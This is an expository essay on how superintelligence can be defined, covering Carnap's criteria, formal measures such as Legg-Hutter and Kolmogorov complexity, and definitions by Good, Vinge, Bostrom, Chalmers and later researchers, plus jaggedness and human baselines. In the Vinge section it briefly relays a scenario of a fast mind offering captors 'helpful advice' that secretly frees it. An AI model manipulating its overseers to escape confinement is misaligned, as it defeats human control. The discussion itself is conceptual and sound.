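# Defining superintelligence: intelligence beyond the human level, and whether it can be defined formally

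## What a definition of superintelligence has to do

Superintelligence means intelligence well beyond the human level across most or all domains. Writers often call a machine with this level of intelligence artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined it in much the same way, and most later writers have used similar definitions. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes ASI as a system whose cognitive abilities surpass those of humans in virtually all domains, and adds that it could set its own goals.

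Defining superintelligence as intelligence beyond the human level assumes that systems can be ranked on a scale of intelligence and that humans occupy a point on it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask on which tasks and types of intelligence a superintelligence must exceed humans, and which humans it should be compared with, but they don't answer in detail. Leaving such questions open has practical effects. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities and argues that there is no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point.

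The scale is the less obvious of the two assumptions. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) points out that people who talk about superintelligence assume the "ladder of intelligence" has rungs above the human one. That doesn't follow merely from intelligence being a matter of degree and humans being imperfect. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can certainly pass us, since their set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. If intelligence instead consists in following certain principles of rational thought, a machine that follows them might beat us on many problems, but on Wang's view there would be no higher level for it to reach. This second argument looks weaker, because Wang allows that animals may follow the principles only in part. Humans may well do the same, which would leave some room above us.

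### Kinds of definition

An informal definition uses ordinary words. For example, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Most people can agree with that, partly because it doesn't specify how wide the range has to be.

An operational definition specifies a test that people can run on real systems. The best-known example is the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 claim that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, concludes that under this definition an AI system that scores 130 on an IQ test is as intelligent as a person who scores 130, and an infant or an illiterate adult who can't take the test has no measurable intelligence.

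A formal definition is stated mathematically, so the facts about a system determine whether it meets the definition or what score it gets. The leading example is the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more. A definition can be formal without being operational, or the reverse. A formula may determine a score that nobody can work out, and a psychologist can run a test without knowing exactly what it measures.

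A measure also differs from a threshold. Blood alcohol concentration is a measure, and the legal limit for driving is a threshold on it. Two countries can agree on how to measure blood alcohol and still set different limits. "Superintelligent" refers to a threshold. Genewein and colleagues describe their thresholds in words. An AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They treat intelligence as a continuum and leave open the precise score for each threshold, so long as the two scores differ significantly. That is enough for their purpose of mapping possible routes from AGI to ASI, but it might not settle whether a system close to a threshold had crossed it.

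We may also be able to compare intelligence without being able to measure it. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this could happen if the ordering is partial, so that some pairs of systems have no order between them, or if there is no natural unit. If one system is better at mathematics and another at negotiation, perhaps neither is more intelligent. Under a partial ordering, a system that was better than us at everything would still rank above us. But we couldn't say it was "well beyond the human level", because that requires a way to say how large a difference is.

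### Carnap's criteria and Wang's use of them

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote the standard account of how to replace an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one. He called the procedure explication, the everyday concept the explicandum, and its replacement the explicatum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives "planet" as a simple example. Until 2006 astronomers had no binding definition, and new discoveries kept raising the question of what to count as a planet. The International Astronomical Union then defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto did not meet this definition.

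In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where the problem was to define probability, Carnap set four requirements for a good explicatum:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are allowed. Everyday usage once counted whales as fish, and zoologists dropped them because the narrower concept served biology better.
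- Exactness: explicit rules fix how to use the concept and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps researchers to state general laws or prove theorems. Temperature does this far better than "warm" or "warmer".
- Simplicity: the concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit. Carnap ranked this last, as a way of choosing between candidates that do about equally well otherwise.

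Each of these is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap stresses that no explicatum is the "correct" one, only better or worse than another for some purpose. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication amounts to changing the subject, because a philosopher puzzled by an everyday concept gets an answer about a different, tidier one. Carnap replied that the change is needed, because many of the original puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear along with it. Strawson's worry has some force for superintelligence. People ask about it because they want to know what a system far more capable than themselves could do, and an exact score that had little to do with that would answer a different question.

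Wang applied the four requirements to intelligence. For Wang, a research project needs a working definition, which sets out how to use a concept, rather than a dictionary definition, which records how people already use it. To meet the similarity requirement, the definition has to apply to a normal human being, or it would be about something else. But it can't depend on human biology or history, because that would rule out machine and animal intelligence from the start. A definition broad enough to include a program for sorting lists would be trivial. To be exact, the definition can't explain intelligence through words such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are just as hard to define. A fruitful definition gives researchers a clear goal, and a simple one makes the concept easier to use.

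Wang cautions that although formal definitions are usually more exact, a definition of intelligence can't be completely formal, because the concept has to apply to things in the world and someone has to interpret the symbols. For example, the axioms of probability are clear as mathematics, yet people still argue over how to apply them. Wang also cautions that the requirements conflict, so any final choice is a weighted sum, and different researchers will choose different weights. Wang's preferred definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", results from such a weighing. Legg and Hutter reject the part about resources, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

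### Four tests

The requirements need some adjustment for superintelligence. Chen observes that only the future can show how fruitful a concept is, and so checks instead whether a definition can be tested at reasonable cost and whether the results match real-world performance. Legg and Hutter list twelve properties they want from a measure of intelligence. Several concern things Carnap's list doesn't single out: freedom from bias towards any culture or species, independence from judges' opinions, and complete specification. Together, these sources yield four tests.

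1. **Fit with clear cases.** Some verdicts are not in dispute. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman at one thing and is not a superintelligence. An agent that acts at random should not outscore one that learns. This is Carnap's similarity, and real-world performance belongs here too.
2. **Exactness.** Two people who know the same facts about a system should reach the same verdict. "Vastly smarter than us" fails.
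3. **Applicability to real systems.** Someone has to be able to find out, at tolerable cost, whether the definition applies or roughly what the score is. Chen's example of a failure is to define intelligence as the total electrical activity of the brain over some period, which is hard to measure with current technology.
4. **Independence from arbitrary choices.** The verdict should not turn on a decision that could as reasonably have gone another way. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning, and another scores 60 in both. With equal weights the first system wins, by 65 to 60. If planning counts double, the second wins, by 60 to about 57.

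Simplicity is not one of the tests, because Carnap used it mainly to break ties. The tests can conflict, much as Wang's requirements do. For example, Chen imagines defining intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 mathematical equations. This definition is exact and easy to apply, but it is far from what we mean by intelligence.

### Agents, machines and programs

The formal proposals draw on a few ideas from computer science. The first is an agent interacting with an environment. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will come up heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the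 reward is $1 or nothing.

With two fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so the player should guess two. The player isn't told about the bias, but an agent that keeps count of the results will discover it and win more than one that always guesses one head. This is why reward can serve as evidence of intelligence in this framework.

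The second idea is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in a paper published in 1937. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry calls these machines simple abstract devices for investigating the extent and limits of computation. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, a machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes on an otherwise blank tape. The head starts on the first stroke and moves right whenever it reads a stroke. When it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops, so three strokes become four. A universal Turing machine can read any other Turing machine's table and input from its own tape and imitate that machine step by step, so it can run any program. An ordinary computer is close to a universal Turing machine, except that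 its memory is limited.

Some tasks are impossible for any Turing machine. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This may be easy for a particular program, but no method works for all of them. To see why, suppose a program H worked for all of them. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". If we give D its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong in at least that case.

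The last idea, Kolmogorov complexity, measures how simple a string of symbols is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is written K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }, where p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits and U is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine that runs p. Legg and Hutter compare a string of a trillion 0s with a long random string. A very short program can print the first by looping a trillion times and printing a 0 on each pass. The second usually needs a program that contains the whole string, because few strings can be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

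Two facts about Kolmogorov complexity matter for the tests. First, no program can compute it for every string, which is a problem for applicability. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest one that prints a string, we'd have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which of them will eventually print the string. Second, the value depends on the reference machine. If each of two machines can imitate the other using a 1,000-bit translation program, their values for any string differ by at most 1,000 bits. That difference hardly matters for a random string of a trillion bits, but it can be much larger than a 20-bit string, and then the choice of machine starts to look arbitrary.

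### Two senses of "computational power"

A superintelligence would presumably be a powerful computer, so one might define it by its computational power. But "computational power" has two meanings, which lead to quite different definitions.

A system's computing speed, the number of elementary operations it performs per second, is distinct from its computability class, the set of problems its kind of machine can solve given unlimited time and memory. A computer a million times faster than today's would finish in a second what now takes eleven and a half days, but the slower machine could eventually solve all the same problems. Legg and Hutter make the same point about quantum computers, which can solve some problems in fewer steps than a classical Turing machine but can't compute anything the classical machine couldn't compute with enough time. Greater speed therefore doesn't bring a machine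 any closer to solving the halting problem. A device that did solve it would belong to a higher computability class than any computer we know how to build, even if it took a year to produce each answer.

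## How superintelligence has been defined

Discussions of superintelligence often start from the statistician I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Good used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. However, a machine could start this explosion without meeting the definition if it surpassed people at designing machines but not at other intellectual activities, such as writing poetry.

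The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superintelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that thinks much faster. Even this could be hard to confine. A person locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly could probably, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" for them that happened to set the prisoner free. "Strong superhumanity" requires more than extra speed, though Vinge found it hard to describe what. Such minds would likely communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, so that they could copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to what would happen.

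Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. His 2014 book drops the comparison with the best human brains and defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of ...". Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, quote this version as the typical account of superintelligence. A later chapter of Bostrom's book returns to the comparison with the best current human minds, but requires superiority only across "many very general" domains. Bostrom called the 2014 definition tentative, so it may be a mistake to read much into its exact wording.

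In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three grades of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also stated two assumptions that other writers leave unstated. He assumed, as a simplification, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system. He also assumed that speed and intelligence are separate, so speeding up a system without changing anything else doesn't make it more intelligent.

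Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, borrows the term AI+ but tries to rely less on a scale of intelligence. Under this stricter definition, an AI+ could not be produced just by making human-level AI "faster, larger (in any relevant sense), or more numerous". Shanahan imagines a society of human-level AIs in a fast-running virtual world, with no need to compete for food or energy. Its progress might eventually reach a limit that an AI+ could pass. Shanahan suggests that this limit is the human habit of treating the self as a subject cut off from the world, and that the same habit is why philosophers never settle the problem of consciousness. But Shanahan also grants that it may be rash to say no human could ever overcome the habit. If one human could, a large enough population of human-level AIs might well include one that could, and overcoming the habit would then not meet the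 stricter definition of AI+.

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, also writing in 2012, set a much lower bar. In an argument about what minds and machines can compute, Wiedermann counted any intelligence above the human level as superintelligence.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades how well a system performs separately from how general it is. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms every human. In the version of this grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero are superhuman but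 narrow, and a system that was superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

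### Who, where, how much and with what

Each definition answers up to four questions: whom the system surpasses, in which domains, by how much, and with what resources.

| Definition | Who is surpassed | Domains | Margin | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any human, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not stated |
| Vinge, weak, 1993 | A human mind at normal speed | Whatever that mind can do | Speed only | Extra speed counts |
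| Vinge, strong, 1993 | A human mind at any speed | Not stated | "Profound" | Extra speed is not enough |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" | Any hardware |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Any hardware |
| Chalmers, AI+, 2010 | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | Any | Extra speed doesn't count |
| Chalmers, AI++, 2010 | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | As far as from mouse to human | Extra speed doesn't count |
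| Shanahan, AI+, 2012 | Human-level AI | Not stated | Beyond what more of the same could reach | Extra speed, size or copies don't count |
| Wiedermann, 2012 | Humans | Not stated | Any | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every human | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Not stated |

The main difference over domains is whether a machine must surpass humans in all of them or nearly all. Taken literally, Good's definition excludes a machine that far surpasses us at everything except writing sonnets. Bostrom's "virtually all" includes it, which is closer to what we mean by superintelligence but leaves open how many exceptions are too many. Bostrom's "domains of interest" also doesn't specify whose interest counts.

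Most of the definitions fail the test of exactness because they specify the margin only as "far", "much" or "greatly". Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is more definite, but it works only if we know how to measure distances on the scale. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 100. AI++ begins at 199 if distance means a difference in scores, but at 10,000 if it means a ratio. Nothing in the idea of intelligence determines which to use. Wiedermann and Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting any margin, but then a system slightly better than every human at everything counts as superintelligent, and most people mean more than that by the word.

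*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to make the margin exact with statistics. It sorts test tasks into families and compares the system's scores with those of teams of human experts. For each family, the margin is

m = (average score of the system − average score of the experts) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The system leads in a family if m reaches a chosen threshold, for example 2, and a superintelligence must lead in every family. It must also show sustained self-improvement, among other things.

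This definition is exact, but it doesn't measure what "greatly" was meant to convey. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, s / √n is 1, so a lead of 2 points is enough. With 10,000 tasks, it is 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 points is enough. A high m means we can be confident that the system is better, but it doesn't show that the system is much better. We could repair the definition by also requiring a minimum lead in points, although someone would have to choose the number.

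The same proposal places the experts and the system under identical constraints, with the same tests, infrastructure and cost limits. Most of the other definitions don't specify how much time, money or equipment each side gets, and this omission matters more than how they word the margin.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

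A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one scientific genius on the level of Newton or Einstein appears for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 alive at once. Collectives are good at problems whose parts people can solve and check separately, such as building a space shuttle.

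Speeding up one worker has a different effect from adding more workers. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone thinking and acting ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly quicker than one. The notes suggest that a comparable speed superintelligence could do everything a collective one could, and at least as well, since it wouldn't have to divide the work or communicate between members. A group may have more varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

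A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we have, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, yet none of them does mathematics. Something about how our brains work sets us apart, and a quality superintelligence would differ from us at least as much as we differ from elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom groups the three forms together because each could eventually create the others. A fast enough mind, for instance, could spend its extra time designing a smarter one.

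The three forms don't fare equally well under the other definitions:

- **Speed.** This is Vinge's weak superhumanity. Chalmers and Shanahan both exclude it. Good and Morris and colleagues don't say whether finishing sooner counts as performing better.
- **Collective.** Shanahan excludes it when the members are merely more copies of human-level AI. Vinge allowed that a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Under Chalmers's definition the answer depends on whether the intelligence measure scores the group as one system.
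- **Quality.** This comes closest to what Vinge and Shanahan were after, and Chalmers's AI++ is similar. But there is a complication. On the reading group's account, a quality superintelligence can do things humans can't do in practice, without necessarily being better at the things they can. Such a system might fall short of Good's definition, and of the top level in *Levels of AGI*, because it merely equalled us at ordinary tasks.

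### Hard cases

The chess program Stockfish is the easiest case. It plays far better than any human but does nothing else, so any definition that requires breadth excludes it. Writers disagree only about what to call such a program. Bostrom is willing to speak of "domain-specific" superintelligence, and Erler and Müller apply the phrase to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and to AlphaZero, which is somewhat less narrow because it also plays Go and the Japanese game shogi. Wiedermann's definition doesn't mention domains, so it excludes either system only if "intelligence" already means something general.

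The definitions disagree much more sharply about an **ordinary human mind running a million times faster**. For Vinge it is weakly superhuman, although he expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years for the mind itself. For Chalmers it is only "AI", because it is exactly as intelligent as it was at normal speed. Shanahan's definition also excludes it.

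Whether the fast mind meets Good's definition depends on whether we compare it with humans over the same clock time or the same hours of thought. In a three-hour exam, it has about 340 years to think. Given a library, it could learn the subject from scratch before answering, and would probably beat most specialists. If both sides get the same number of hours of thought, it does no better than any other ordinary person and loses to the specialists. Good didn't specify which comparison to use. Ordinary usage seems to favour clock time, since a rival that produced a century of research every hour would worry us even if we knew it was thinking at an ordinary level.

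Whether a sped-up human mind is superintelligent may also depend on whose mind it is. Bostrom's speed superintelligence can do all that "a human intellect" can do, but faster. If the mind belongs to someone who could never follow advanced mathematics, extra time may not help, in which case the sped-up mind would not surpass the best human brains in practically every field. Einstein's mind sped up a million times is a much stronger candidate than an average person's mind sped up by the same amount.

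Vinge's example of a speeded-up dog shows why someone might leave speed out of a definition of superintelligence. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would "add up to any human insight." Presumably it wouldn't, so the fast dog doesn't meet any definition that requires a system to surpass humans at human tasks. Bostrom (1998) used the same example in *FAQ* to distinguish weak superintelligence from strong. If no amount of speed makes a dog brain equivalent to a human one, there could also be minds that no human brain could match at any speed.

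That conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because a person with pencil and paper, unlike a dog, can follow written instructions, including those of a computer program. A person who carries out one step per second, sped up a million times, would carry out a million steps per second, about as many as a computer from around 1980. With enough paper and patience, that person could work through a smarter machine's program without understanding it. It is unclear whether the person would then have matched the machine or only served as its hardware. Bostrom conceded in the same text that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence may be "not at all clear-cut". Vinge noted that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better at high speed, which suggests that a mind's organisation matters as well as its speed.

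A large corporation can do many things that no individual can. *Are corporations superintelligent*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. It also points out that no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute. Bostrom's 1998 paper does not count corporations as superintelligent, because they are not intellects and are worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

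One objection to the second reason is that a company can send someone to talk to you. *Superintelligence 5* considers a shop employee who stops a customer from stealing chewing gum. The company responds as quickly as any individual would, but it isn't using its greater intelligence at that moment. It used that intelligence to hire and train the employee, perhaps months or years earlier. If we do credit a company with whatever its members can do, it matches humans in almost every area, but it still doesn't greatly exceed them in all of them. A company that hires the world's best chess player, for example, is only as good at chess as that player. Corporations therefore don't exceed humans by enough to meet Bostrom's definition, even if we are generous about what counts as an intellect.

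Existing corporations do not count as collective superintelligences, because a collective must vastly outperform any current cognitive system, and corporations are among those systems. By the same standard, today's humanity might look close to superintelligent compared with the humans of the Pleistocene, who were perhaps a thousandth as numerous and had no writing or cities. Some recent definitions apply a group standard to every candidate. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "superintelligence" for capabilities beyond those of large groups of top human experts combined, and Genewein and colleagues likewise compare an ASI with large organisations of humans. A machine far better than any one person at everything would meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence but might not meet these.

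## Where the human level lies

By October 2025 the best language models predicted world events better than a typical member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. So whether AI had reached the human level at forecasting depends on the human baseline, meaning the person or group, with stated tools and time, that a system must surpass to count as beyond the human level.

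We have to choose a baseline, because a forecasting score only means something when compared with the scores of groups whose ability we already have a feel for, such as ordinary members of the public or CIA analysts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Choosing a baseline

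*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses comparing a model with either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Data on ordinary adults may be easier to find, but experts are often the more useful comparison where safety or money is at stake. For example, the average adult can't write code, so beating the average adult at coding is little evidence that a model could break into computer systems.

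Comparing a system with an expert in each field sets a demanding standard. Nobody is an expert in everything, so a system that equalled a good specialist in every field would already have broader expertise than any human. Genewein and colleagues think such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

A group of people can also outperform its individual members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compared models with superforecasters, and a reader objected that each model was compared with the median forecast of a crowd. Taking the median removes many individual errors, so a model could do worse than the crowd and still outperform most of its members.

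The human level also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, which they admit is a simplification, since in practice both will probably have calculators, search engines and code generators. Tools also make it harder to say who achieved what, as in the search for elliptic curves of high rank, where the rank counts the independent families of solutions that can be written as fractions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the record rose from at least 29 in 2024 to at least 32 by November 2026, after people using AI had searched roughly ten billion billion curves. But all the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies discovered in 2006, and there is no sign that any person or computer has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. We could count these records as human achievements or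 as AI ones, but if we count them as human, the human level rises whenever someone releases a better model.

The human level also depends on how much time the human has. A model that answers within a minute might beat an expert who has an hour but lose to the same expert given a month. A short time limit makes the human baseline almost useless for research problems, because no human would solve one in an hour, so any system that solved one at all would count as superhuman.

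### Ten years with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the level of the median person today. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, though these models still lack generality.

ASI is meant to be a clear step above this. An ASI must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of experts, about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. These experts coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. The ASI should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, so that it solves the problem in a year or less. The group can recruit from the whole human population, and the ASI is compared with the best the group could achieve, whether through one brilliant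 individual or a team of the ideal size. Genewein and colleagues set the bar this high partly because a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they wanted to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives.

The 2010 cutoff is meant to stop the human level from rising as tools and education improve. Without it, people could in the extreme case match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. No system could then outperform humans, since anything it did would count as something humans can do. Genewein and colleagues assume that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build an ASI.

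It might be enough to build lesser tools, though. Suppose the task is Go. In 2010 no program could beat the best professionals, but AlphaGo did so in 2016. Tens of thousands of experts with ten years might well build something similar, even on older computers, and a superintelligence would then have to beat their program rather than their best player. The same applies wherever a specialised program outperforms people, so the threshold may be higher than it looks. The date is also somewhat arbitrary. A group starting from the technology of 2020 would have much better AI, and one starting from 1990 would have no web.

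A more serious problem is that nobody can carry out the comparison. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put 200,000 years of work into one problem, and an ASI has to outperform the group on virtually all problems. So we have to guess how the group would have done. The threshold is much more exact than "greatly exceeds" and clearly excludes AlphaGo, but we can't apply it directly to a real system.

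Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition by "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. This definition needs no cut-off date, and in principle we could test it by running the system both ways. Because the people in the group are free to ignore the system and do the work themselves, a system can pass only if it performs about as well alone as the group could with or without its help.

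They give two reasons for preferring their original definition. First, obsolescence sets a higher bar, possibly much higher if AI can keep amplifying what humans do far into the range of superintelligence. Second, the term could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if they could add no useful thinking to a powerful ASI, they would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. This second reason seems to be more about the name than the definition, and a different name would fix it. The first is stronger, because a system could be far ahead of every human organisation and still fail to qualify if people working with it made it noticeably better.

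### Jagged profiles

The human level is harder to locate because AI systems' abilities are jagged, far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who gets a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and a confident mistake on another that seems much the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI made management consultants substantially better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that appeared similar.

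*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for several models and found similar unevenness in each, with the abilities ranked in largely the same order. Memory for facts and concepts, language and social cognition were among the strongest. Planning actions and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. Some models were better overall, and two Gemini 3 models did best.

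Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness. People are uneven too, so a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. For each task i, they calculate

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the human standard deviation. They then cap z at a chosen limit, for example 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped values across all the tasks. A model that is better than humans by the same number of standard deviations on every task has a J of 0, and so does one that is equally worse on every task.

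The worked example uses two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z of −1.02. J is then 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z values were 2.29 and 0.47, and its J was lower, at 0.91, because it improved most on ARC-AGI-1, where its predecessor had done badly.

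The result still depends on the baseline. In the example, the mathematics score is relative to experts and the puzzle score is relative to people in general. Compared with average adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model. The cap is also a problem if the index is used for superintelligence. A z of 3 is roughly the 99.9th percentile of humans, so a system at that level on every task gets the same scores as one that is far better. The cap is fine for describing the models of early 2026, which is what Morris and colleagues had in mind.

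A jagged system has to improve its weakest abilities to be superintelligent "across virtually all domains", and its average doesn't matter much. Morris and colleagues describe general intelligence as a floor from which the peaks rise, and the floor determines how far a system has got towards AGI. Suppose a system is ten standard deviations above humans on 80 tasks and one below them on another 20. Its average lead is 7.8 standard deviations, but it does worse than humans on a fifth of the tasks, which is too many for "virtually all".

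How many exceptions a system has can depend on how we divide up the tasks. If planning is one of twenty domains, a system that surpasses us at everything except planning does so in 95% of them. If we split planning into ten domains, such as planning journeys, budgets and experiments, the same system surpasses us in 19 of 29, or about 66%. Counting domains also doesn't show how much they depend on each other. A system that can't plan will struggle to run a company, however good it is at accounting and law.

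One objection to a definition based on the weakest abilities is that it picks out the wrong moment. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that a system's best performance matters where a single success is enough, as with a mathematical proof or a new drug, and its worst matters where a single failure could be catastrophic. A system could therefore transform mathematics, or become very dangerous, long before its weakest abilities reached the human level. Morris and colleagues expect that highly jagged systems could change society before AGI arrives. This seems right, and it is a reason to pay attention to such systems, but not to call them superintelligent. Morris and colleagues also allow that jaggedness might be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at. The step from most domains to virtually all of them could then be short.

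### The systems of late 2026

The table compares AI systems with three baselines on three kinds of task. The expert group is the one used in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI.

| Task | Typical adult | Professionals | Expert group, ten years, 2010 technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the local smoothing conjecture | Surpassed | Surpassed | Unknown |
| Freelance projects | Probably surpassed on most | Matched by Claude Fable 5 on 15.8% of projects | Not surpassed |
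| Forecasting world events | Surpassed | Teams tied, but the best individuals are still ahead | Almost certainly not surpassed |

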